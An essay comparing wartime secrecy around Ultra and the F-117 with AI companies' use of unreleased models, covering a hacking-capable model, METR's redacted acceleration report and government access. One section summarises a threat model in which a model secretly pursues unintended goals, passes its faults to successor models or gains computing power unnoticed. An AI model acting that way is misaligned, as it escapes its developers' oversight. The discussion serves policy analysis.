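Unlike the Germans with Ultra, the Soviets knew about American stealth, and they understood the science behind it. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) judged from open Soviet publications that the Soviets understood the theory about as well as the Americans did. The agency thought they might already have started their own stealth programme.

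The agency expected the Soviets to coat some existing aircraft and cruise missiles with radar-absorbing material during the 1980s, making them look about a tenth as large to a radar in front of them. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of apparent size, a radar that could detect an uncoated aircraft at 200 miles would still detect a coated one at about 112. That could help in a battle, but it was a much smaller reduction than the F-117 achieved by combining shape and coating. The agency did not expect a purpose-built Soviet stealth aircraft until the 1990s.

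The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), an estimate for the whole American intelligence community, forecast that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade. Few of the reasons Mahnken lists for this had much to do with secrecy. Soviet sensors and computers were not good enough, the air defence system was too vast and expensive to change quickly, new equipment took years to develop, and the country lacked advanced ranges for measuring radar cross-section. A complete set of F-117 blueprints would have helped Soviet engineers, but they would still have had to design, build and install new radars across the country.

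The CIA's *US Stealth Programs and Technology* (1988) examined how the Soviets used the Western press. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* reports that one aviation journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 per cent of the references to American and European press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The CIA concluded that the Soviets probably had a good understanding of the American programmes and might already be building a prototype of their own. The 40 per cent figure covers only press references, so it leaves out what Soviet spies supplied. For example, an engineer at Hughes, an American electronics company, had sold Moscow information about the B-2's radar.

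Published information was enough to establish that the F-117 existed, but its details were unreliable. In *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, Sweetman (1986) told Washington Post readers that the government was hiding at least 50 Lockheed strike fighters. Lockheed was building a secret attack aircraft, but the Air Force had only about half that many at the time. Even American intelligence analysts had trouble getting the details. Richelson found that a diagram marked Top Secret in the 1985 estimate came from a magazine, whose guess at the aircraft's shape was badly wrong and would have misled any Soviet designer who relied on it.

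The United States could also judge Soviet progress from the inside. Adolf Tolkachev, a senior engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985, while Lockheed was developing the F-117 and the aircraft was entering service. The Allies had a similar advantage with Ultra, because they could search German messages for signs of alarm after each attack based on decrypts.

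To remove an advantage, a rival has to learn that the capability exists, find out enough about how it works, and then build and install a countermeasure. The Germans had the expertise to make Enigma much harder to break, and the rewirable reflector already existed, but they did not accept that the Allies could work out the machine's settings. The Soviets knew the capability existed before the F-117 flew, but they lacked precise information about the aircraft, and even with it they would have needed many years to build and install a countermeasure.

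## How the secrets became public

A rival that fails to work out a secret may still read about it in a newspaper. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known in advance where the Japanese fleet would strike. The article named the Japanese warships and credited naval intelligence. The information had come from decrypted Japanese messages, and Japan could have cut off access to them by changing its codes.

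### Two close calls during the war

Prados (2017), who published the government's records of the case, traces the story to Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* correspondent. Johnston had survived the sinking of the aircraft carrier *Lexington* and was sailing home on a navy transport. On 31 May the ship received a message from Admiral Nimitz listing the Japanese forces approaching Midway. Johnston first told the navy that he had overheard officers discussing the ships, then said later the same day that he had found a list on a table while packing. Navy analysts noticed that his article repeated even the mistakes in Nimitz's message.

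President Roosevelt and Navy Secretary Knox wanted to prosecute, but the case was weak. The navy had accredited Johnston in a hurry, and he had never signed a promise to submit his work to the censors. The censorship code did not forbid naming enemy warships. Under the Espionage Act, prosecutors would have had to prove intent to harm the United States. Even so, the government announced in August that a grand jury would hear the evidence. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, then refused to let intelligence officers testify, because a trial would keep the story in the news. The jurors never learned why the article mattered, and they refused to indict anyone.

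The government probably drew more attention to the leak by announcing a prosecution. Luckily, few Japanese were in a position to notice. The FBI found that Japanese diplomats and businessmen had very little chance to read about the affair before they left the United States on 18 June. The Americans were still reading Japanese naval messages the following spring, when they learned of Yamamoto's flight.

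The second near-disclosure came during the 1944 presidential election. Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, was attacking Roosevelt's conduct of the war. According to HistoryNet, people in Washington expected him to make a speech about Pearl Harbor, and he had somehow learned that the Americans had broken Japan's diplomatic cipher. Voters might well have asked why a government reading Japan's messages had not seen the attack coming.

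On 25 September General Marshall wrote to Dewey, asking him either to keep the letter's contents secret or to return it without reading further. Dewey would not promise secrecy. He thought he already knew some of what the letter contained, and he doubted that Marshall had written without Roosevelt's knowledge. Two days later Marshall sent a second letter, giving his word that the president knew nothing about it and asking Dewey to keep secret only what he had not learned elsewhere.

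In his letter, a copy of which the NSA has released, Marshall explained that the Americans were still reading the same diplomatic codes. Their main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe was the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his conversations with Hitler to Tokyo. Marshall also described how easily such a source could disappear. After American agents secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the codebreakers, Japan changed the code its military attachés used worldwide. More than a year later, the Americans still could not read the new one.

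Dewey kept the secret because Marshall persuaded him by telling him more about it, a considerable risk with a political opponent. In the *Tribune* case, by contrast, the navy had refused to explain itself, and the prosecution had failed.

The Americans revealed their Japanese codebreaking soon after the war, when the congressional committee on Pearl Harbor examined the decrypts in public. Its published hearings included Marshall's second letter, which mentioned that the Allies possessed other codes, "German as well as Japanese". The disclosure dismayed British officials, because historians might now ask about German ciphers. Most people did not learn that the Allies had broken those ciphers until almost thirty years later.

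### Why Britain stayed silent

*Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) uses official files to explain how Britain kept Ultra secret for so long. GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, wanted to protect its methods for use against future enemies. It also feared that Germans who learned about Ultra would say they had not been fairly beaten. After 1918, German nationalists had exploited a similar myth that traitors at home had caused the country's defeat.

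Britain could burn its own records or lock them up, but the Allies were also capturing German, Italian and Japanese ones. A historian who compared the two sides' documents might notice that Allied commanders had reacted to enemy moves faster than any spy could have reported them. In July 1945 a committee of British intelligence officials therefore recommended telling the official historians about Ultra and ordering them to leave it out. Other officials would check the historians' work and censor the memoirs of senior figures. Aldrich calls the official histories the last deception operation of the war. At the end of July, the Joint Intelligence Committee warned that the existence of Ultra should "NEVER be disclosed".

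Even Churchill had to change his memoirs. He wanted to print wartime telegrams in them, but GCHQ worried that Soviet codebreakers could match the published words to an enciphered copy and use the match to break other messages. Bletchley Park's Bombes had depended on guessed phrases in much the same way. Stewart Menzies explained the danger to Churchill over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was not impressed, but he agreed to paraphrase the telegrams.

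Senior intelligence officials doubted that the arrangement would last. In Donald McLachlan's 1968 book on naval intelligence, asterisks marked many of the places where he had to remove material about Ultra.

### Were other countries still using Enigma?

A popular explanation for Britain's silence is that other governments were still using Enigma. In one version, Britain sold or gave captured machines to former colonies and then read their messages. Aldrich writes that diplomats from poorer countries, especially in Africa, used Enigmas and similar devices until the machines wore out in the 1970s, but his only source is a 2002 talk by David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking.

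ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* reports that Mark Baldwin, a British specialist, asked an audience that included many Enigma experts for evidence of such sales. The only cases they knew of were thirty machines that had gone to Israel and one in a private collection that had come from Argentina.

East Germany did keep using Enigma after the war. Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025), a reprinted NSA history article, describes how the Americans read the messages of the East German police in Berlin until the mid-1950s. The messages were mostly about fires and minor arrests, but the Americans gave them high priority, probably because they were tapping East German cables from a secret tunnel and wanted to know whether the police had noticed. They ran the last Bombe job in 1956. The machines therefore remained useful for about a decade after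 Germany's surrender, contrary to what RUSI reports. However, East German messages cannot explain Britain's silence between 1956 and 1974.

There is better evidence that codebreakers wanted to hide how skilled they were. Ultra remained sensitive partly because British and American agencies still relied on methods developed during the war, according to Thin Pinstriped Line's *Sir Winston Churchill and the 1960s Ultra Security Breach* (2025). Louis Tordella, a senior NSA official, made a similar point in *The Ultra Secret by F.W. Winterbotham*, a secret review of Winterbotham's book. He warned that foreign governments could now see what the Allies had achieved against a difficult machine in the 1940s, and might work out what the same agencies could do with modern computers and improve their own ciphers. Britain and the United States had good reason to fear this even if no other country still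 owned an Enigma.

### Winterbotham and the end of the secret

The first book about the breaking of Enigma appeared in Polish in 1967, and few people outside Poland noticed it. Gustave Bertrand, who had worked with the Poles as a French intelligence officer, published another in 1973. Campbell writes in *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* that it also attracted little attention. Britain had shared the secret with Polish and French codebreakers and could not prosecute foreigners for publishing it abroad.

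By then the British government was preparing to reveal part of the story. Kim Philby's memoirs, published in 1968, had made British intelligence look incompetent. In the same year, the government cut the normal closure period for its records from fifty years to thirty. It decided to open its wartime files in 1972 and planned to release some codebreaking records soon afterwards.

Burke Trend, the government's most senior official, and Dick White, who oversaw British intelligence, also wanted an official history of intelligence in the war. To reassure the secret services, they proposed that the history describe what intelligence had contributed but not how the services had obtained it. Prime Minister Harold Wilson agreed in 1969 to let historians start work but did not promise to publish the result. His successor, Edward Heath, had doubts but let the project go ahead in 1971.

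J.C. Masterman, who had run the committee that controlled Britain's double agents, was the first to test whether the government would enforce secrecy. In 1972 he published an account of the agents in the United States, where the Official Secrets Act did not apply. MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service wanted him prosecuted. The foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, had been at Masterman's old Oxford college and refused to "lock up the best amateur spin bowler in England". Masterman did not mention Ultra, but a careful reader could work out that the British had some way of checking whether the Germans believed the double agents.

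Winterbotham published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, breaking the oath of lifelong secrecy that he had administered to recruits during the war. He wrote from memory and made many mistakes. Tordella found it absurd that he thought the Japanese navy used Enigma. Winterbotham also described a single codebreaking machine, although by 1944 there were almost 200 British Bombes and more than 100 American ones. Tordella thought these errors were fortunate because they hid part of the truth. The historian Max Hastings, whom Macfilos quotes, turned down an offer to review the book because it sounded like "sensationalist nonsense".

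Many intelligence officials opposed the publication of Winterbotham's book. Others in government thought it would help repair the damage Philby had done. They also knew that Ultra would probably come out anyway, because a journalist, Anthony Cave Brown, was well into writing a book about it, which appeared in 1975. Prosecuting Winterbotham would have confirmed that his story was broadly true, much as a trial of the *Tribune* might have alerted Japan. His book ended the secret for the public, but he could publish it partly because the government no longer thought Ultra worth fighting hard to protect.

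### Veterans and historians

The public could now buy a book about Ultra, but most of the people who had worked on it still could not discuss it. In December 1974 a minister told Parliament that the Official Secrets Act and their wartime promises still applied (Hansard, 1974). In January 1978 the foreign secretary, David Owen, allowed veterans to say that they had worked on enemy messages and to describe how commanders had used them. They still could not explain how they had broken the ciphers (Hansard, 1978). Margaret Thatcher kept this restriction when she became prime minister (Hansard, 1979).

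One veteran's son recalled in Macfilos that there was "much discontent" among people who had kept quiet for thirty years. His father had served in a Special Liaison Unit and had grown so used to silence that he hardly wanted to talk even once he was allowed to. There is little direct evidence of how widespread this discontent was.

Gordon Welchman, a leading Bletchley Park codebreaker, published the first book with technical details in 1982. Greenberg writes that Welchman's publishers eventually withdrew it under pressure from the NSA and GCHQ. The agencies were apparently more worried by his accurate description of the methods than by Winterbotham's inaccurate account of the results.

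The records came out much more slowly than the publicity suggested. The government released the first decrypts in October 1977, and the official history by Hinsley and his colleagues appeared in five volumes between 1979 and 1990. Thatcher held back two of the volumes for almost a decade. The government did not release reports based on German army and air force messages until January 1996. The codebreakers had destroyed many of the original decrypts during the war (Hansard, 1996). When John Ferris later wrote GCHQ's first authorised history, the agency still would not show him its post-1945 work on diplomatic messages, according to the Jersey Evening Post.

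Historians had to reconsider how much the Allies had known. Aldrich thinks much of the military history of the war needed rewriting. Campbell, writing in 1988, thought the early predictions of wholesale revision had been an overreaction. By then historians broadly agreed that Ultra had been decisive in stopping Rommel's advance on Egypt in 1942, in the Atlantic, and in the deception before the Normandy landings. Earlier histories of these campaigns had left out one of the main reasons the Allies won.

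Secrecy had also distorted the history of computing. Bletchley Park had used an early electronic computer, Colossus, to help break the German teleprinter cipher, and historians had known very little about it. In *Ultra revelations*, Randell (2017) recalls using the excitement over Winterbotham's book to ask the government again for information. In July 1975 he received permission to investigate the machine and publish what he found.

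The partial disclosures also introduced errors. Winterbotham's story about Coventry appeared three years before the first decrypts were released and five years before the official history, so few readers could check it. Campbell suggests that such stories may have encouraged the government to publish its own account.

### Stealth and the election of 1980

The press was reporting on stealth research before the F-117 existed. Westwick found that American trade magazines were already mentioning it in 1975, two years before the Pentagon restricted the programme. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer of the *Armed Forces Journal* wrote a fairly detailed article from unclassified sources but agreed to a Pentagon request not to print it, according to the House Armed Services Committee's 1981 report on later leaks, *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information*.

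By the summer of 1980 so many officials, contractors and members of Congress knew about stealth that William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, did not expect to hide it much longer. When the *Washington Post* mentioned a bomber "invisible to enemy radar" in June, he and his colleagues said nothing and hoped that nobody would pursue the story. In August *Aviation Week*, the *Post* and ABC reported on stealth. On 20 August Perry told members of a House committee in a briefing that absolute secrecy was essential. That evening ABC showed drawings of the aircraft. Two days later Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the technology existed.

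Brown (1980), in *Statement on Stealth Technology*, said the leaks had made a denial neither appropriate nor credible. He later told the House investigators that refusing to comment would have amounted to confirmation and led reporters to compete for more. He had decided against trying to discredit the story because that would have meant deceiving the public. He hoped to create a "firebreak" by admitting that stealth existed and setting stricter rules about the details.

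His critics suspected that he was trying to help President Jimmy Carter win re-election. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and his opponents accused him of neglecting defence. News of a better bomber would help him answer them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* reported another suspicion, that officials wanted to stop Congress from ordering a new bomber of conventional design.

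Schemmer gave the critics their best evidence. He testified that Perry had contacted him on 18 August, offered him information about stealth and seemed anxious to see it in print by the 21st. Schemmer thought releasing the information was irresponsible. In a newspaper report, *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* (1980), he called the release a "directed leak for political purposes". But he also said he had the impression that the Pentagon wanted the story out because of the earlier leaks, which fits Brown's explanation.

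Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the navy, testified that officials had told him Carter had approved the first leaks to create an excuse for the announcement. Carter denied it. The House investigators could not establish who was right about the leaks, but they concluded that Brown had held the press conference to make the administration look good in an election year. A Democrat chaired the investigation, which makes its criticism of a Democratic president more persuasive.

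Damage limitation alone does not easily explain why Perry approached Schemmer, who had held back his article for two years. But the secret was spreading, and Brown did protect the most important details. He talked mainly about a bomber and did not mention that Lockheed was already building a stealth attack aircraft. The programme's growth probably made some announcement unavoidable within a year or so, while the election influenced its timing and how proudly Brown spoke.

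General Richard Ellis, who commanded the American bomber force, had wanted the Pentagon to discredit the *Post*'s story. He believed years of warning would let the Soviets defeat the new aircraft. The Soviets did get years of warning, but they still had no effective defence against the F-117 when it went into service.

### How reporters found the F-117

After 1980 reporters gradually learned that there was also a stealth fighter, but they got its name and shape wrong. Many called it the F-19, because the Air Force had apparently skipped that number between the F-18 and the F-20. In 1986 the Testor Corporation, an American model maker, released a plastic "F-19" kit with smooth, curving surfaces. The real aircraft, the F-117, had flat panels.

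The crash near Bakersfield in July 1986 gave reporters a place and a pilot to investigate. The *Washington Post* soon reported that about fifty stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the real number. Within days the *Sacramento Bee* described the base at Tonopah.

After the second F-117 crash, in October 1987, one of the unit's A-7s crashed too. Reporters discovered that its pilot belonged to the 4450th Tactical Group, as had the pilot killed at Bakersfield. The A-7s had been an effective disguise for years, but they became a clue once reporters knew the unit's name. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, outside experts noticed that the group seemed to have the only A-7s left in the active forces, and guessed that its pilots used them to practise in daylight because the stealth aircraft flew only at night.

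The Pentagon confirmed the F-117's existence on 10 November 1988. The local newspaper's headline the next day was "Surprise, Surprise—It Exists".

The official concern about the cost of secrecy is believable, but it was probably not the only reason for the announcement. The announcement saved little money at first, because Tonopah's staff still flew to work and could not talk about their jobs. It did allow pilots to fly in daylight. The Air Force was also about to show the B-2 to the public, so hiding a smaller and older stealth aircraft made less sense. The Pentagon made the announcement two days after the presidential election, which avoided another argument about votes.

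### Who controlled the disclosures

The table compares the ways in which these secrets came out or nearly did.

| Route | Main examples | How much control the owner had |
|---|---|---|
| Memoir | Winterbotham, 1974 | Some, since the government could have tried to stop him |
| Ally | Polish and French books, 1967 and 1973 | Almost none |
| Accident | The F-117 crashes, 1986 and 1987 | Some over the wreckage, little over the reporting |
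| Electoral politics | Dewey, 1944; Brown, 1980 | Little over a challenger, a great deal over its own announcement |
| Growth of the programme | Stealth by 1980 | Enough to delay disclosure, not to prevent it |
| Loss of reason to hide | Decrypts released in 1977; F-117 announced in 1988 | The most, including the date and the details |

Even the most controlled disclosures came after the government had lost part of the secret. Before Winterbotham wrote his book, British officials had planned to release records, but the book came out first. The Pentagon chose the day it acknowledged the F-117, but reporters had already identified the unit and its base. Both governments protected the technical details better than the fact that the capability existed.

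The delay also made it harder to hold anyone responsible. The first official inquiry into Pearl Harbor had to leave out the codebreaking, and Marshall admitted to Dewey that parts of its report therefore seemed incomplete. General Freyberg died in 1963, when nobody could openly discuss what he had learned from Ultra about Crete. Campbell noted that several of the best witnesses died within a few years of publishing their accounts. Historians would never have heard from them if Winterbotham had waited another ten years.

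Secrecy about stealth raised a more immediate problem because it hid public spending. Sweetman complained in 1986 that the Pentagon was hiding tens of billions of dollars of spending. The official cost figures for the B-2 programme were secret, and estimates ranged from $35 billion to $80 billion. Some members of Congress received briefings, but voters could not judge whether the aircraft were worth the price until the government had bought most of the F-117s.

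Officials may also keep withholding records after the danger has passed. The government conceded that national security no longer required secrecy for the grand jury records from the *Tribune* case, but still fought their release in court on procedural grounds. The records stayed sealed until December 2016.

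## How AI companies use models they have not released

In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school pupils. It did not intend to release the model for months. OpenAI had revealed that the model existed and given one measure of its ability, but outsiders could not test it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney, AI Frontiers, 2025), an essay on models that only their makers can use, opens with this example.

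Most models go through a similar period. Acharya and Delaney note that the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each spent months inside their companies, where staff tested and refined them. Companies also build some tools only for themselves. In 2025 Google's engineers had a coding assistant called Gemini for Google, which the company had trained on its private data.

Companies delay releasing models partly for safety testing and partly because of competition. If a model helps engineers build the next model faster, a company that sells it gives its competitors the same help. Withholding a model also prevents competitors from distilling it, which means training a weaker model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using thousands of accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to Axios' *Behind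 the Curtain*.

AI companies decide what to withhold for their own commercial and safety reasons. With Ultra and the F-117, governments made that decision and could threaten to prosecute anyone who talked.

### Models that outsiders do not know about

Outsiders seldom learn of a model before its maker mentions it. An exception came in July 2025, when an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Many of these could have been test versions or variants of models already on sale, so the number doesn't show that xAI was hiding anything powerful.

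*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledged a significant gap in what the public knows about companies' internal use of AI (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). Even less is known about China. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". He was warning Americans against complacency, and Axios quoted no specific example from him.

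Some companies reveal unreleased models later, or publish only their test scores. The public record covers only the models that companies chose to mention and a few that leaked, so it can't show how many others exist.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available because the model was too good at hacking. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and called its hacking ability a "step up" from that of other leading models.

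Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks was more unusual than its ability to find them. Attackers had exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of discovered flaws, because experts needed a lot of time to build a working attack. Mythos could build one by itself, perhaps within minutes or hours.

The same ability also helps defenders, because a company that finds a flaw first can repair it. Anthropic therefore gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven founding partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits across the programme.

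Anthropic made Mythos's existence public and advertised how well it performed, but restricted who could use it. The software flaws that Mythos found needed more secrecy than the model did, because attackers could exploit each flaw until someone fixed it.

Restricting Mythos could only give defenders a temporary head start. At least one group gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors, and Just Security expected OpenAI, Google and eventually Chinese companies to build models with similar abilities. After about two months, on 9 June, Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

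### Discoveries by unreleased models

In mathematics, companies have often credited their unreleased models with discoveries when they could have let their staff take the credit. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which overturned two long-standing assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two of them then simplified and strengthened.

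On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. The mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument and the company's researchers confirmed it.

A company can credit an unreleased model with a proof while giving away little about the model. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, and a famous result is excellent publicity. Rivals learn that the model exists and can solve at least one very hard problem, but they can't tell from the proof how many other problems it failed to solve, how much computing power it used, or how the company trained it.

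Outsiders would find it much harder to identify what an unreleased model contributed to ordinary software or to the design of a later model. In those cases they depend on what the company reports.

### AI that helps to build AI

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it sells shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, based on the filing, that Claude now writes 90 per cent of its own code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

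The share of code that AI writes overstates how much of the work it does, because someone still has to decide what to build and judge whether it is good. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it deserves some caution.

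Both figures are evidence of heavy internal use, but they don't separate released versions of Claude from unreleased ones, so they don't show how much Anthropic gained from having models that nobody else had.

Anthropic had a reason to publish these numbers, since investors want to know that its products work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as describing a business plan built around "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

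METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work.

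METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. The table shows how the estimate changes with the method.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
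|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

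The index included models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that this was important because someone who looked only at public models could have concluded that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He notes that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the unreleased models strengthen the case for a speed-up more than they change its estimated size.

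METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, then on a simple reading it would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported early signs that it might soon do so.

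Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. They had the scores and other data that Anthropic agreed to show them.

### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic could remove any non-public information before METR published. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

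Readers of the report therefore learn roughly how fast Anthropic is progressing but very little about how. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. A competitor could use this information to decide which research to copy and which to abandon. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

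METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement easier to trust. But it relies on companies for access, and it admitted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also dropped one planned part of the assessment, a check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

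An earlier Anthropic report, published in August 2026, covered the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research too much. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

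METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was technically accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real number was lower. But readers could not tell how close the company was to 2, or how unsure it was whether it was above or below that number. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed them better.

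In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amendment to its share filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

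METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had also relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including an internal survey of how staff used the company's models.

On 27 November Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

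Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have to keep the material unpublished, but argued that it could still show the material privately to a committee that had to judge the risks. Anthropic's letter had not explained why a confidential copy would help its competitors. The company may have feared a leak, but it had already shown METR's staff the same evidence.

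### Concerns about internal use

When Stix and colleagues wrote their study in April 2025, they thought there were hardly any rules for internal use. They worried less about secrecy itself than about what a very capable model could do inside a company while few people were watching. Such a model might have fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers and more access to the company's systems. The company might also use it for especially important work, such as AI research.

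Their first main concern was loss of control. Suppose a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the company uses it to help design the next model. The first model could pass its faults on to its successor or gain access to more computing power before anyone noticed. Acharya and Delaney warned that sabotage posed a similar danger, because an attacker who corrupted a model used to train others might affect every later generation.

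The second was concentration of power. A company could use its models to speed up its research, get further ahead by building better models, use those to speed up its research again, and eventually gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions. If it did this with unreleased models, governments and the public might not realise until it was too late to respond.

Stix and colleagues also predicted that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves, some of them permanently. By December 2026 the public record only partly supported this. Companies had held models back for months, but Anthropic released a model of the Mythos class about two months after announcing the first. A company also gives up income by not selling a model, and Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. However, the public record would not include a model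 that a company had permanently kept to itself without announcing it.

They proposed that companies test models for hidden goals before using them internally, set rules on who may use them, and create boards to oversee that use. Companies would also plan with governments for emergencies and share information about a model's abilities and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies, without having to publish everything. METR's work at Anthropic provided some of this outside scrutiny, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily and controlled what the public could read.

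### What governments have done

Governments have had access to some models that the public could not use, most clearly Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In March 2026 the US Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Just Security, several agencies worked around the ban to test how Mythos could help with defence. One was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The center also announced agreements with three more companies to test their models before release.

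In these cases, governments tested models for safety and defence. Just Security does not report that any agency used Mythos to spy or attack. An agency could keep such use secret even if the company had announced the model publicly.

The American government has also tried to limit who else could use these models. It reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everyone. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026), a hostile account of the decision, blamed an old political grudge.

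The government acted openly in the June case, and both models were already publicly known. But Axios suggested that American developers might now hesitate to show their most capable models, for fear that officials would intervene again. The companies would then be the ones keeping secrets, although the government would have unintentionally encouraged them.

In these cases, no government is publicly known to have told a company to hide a model or understate its progress. A secret order that everyone obeyed would leave little public trace, so these cases can't rule one out.

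## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The closest AI parallel to Ultra became public in the first week of December 2026. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

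Britain also found weaknesses in a widely used cipher and kept its methods secret. But it needed Germany to keep using Enigma, whereas the two companies want everyone to replace the weak cryptography as soon as possible. An unreleased model that only writes software for its maker raises different problems, so the comparison has to treat a model separately from the flaws it finds.

### Comparisons already in use

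Laird (2026), in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, likens the secrecy around decrypts to the way companies now guard their models and training data. He argues that governments must decide what to share and what to conceal, as the Allies did, and expects that no country will keep an AI advantage to itself for long.

Laird repeats the poorly supported claim that the Allies chose which convoys to sacrifice to protect Ultra. These alleged sacrifices are therefore a weak precedent for silence about AI.

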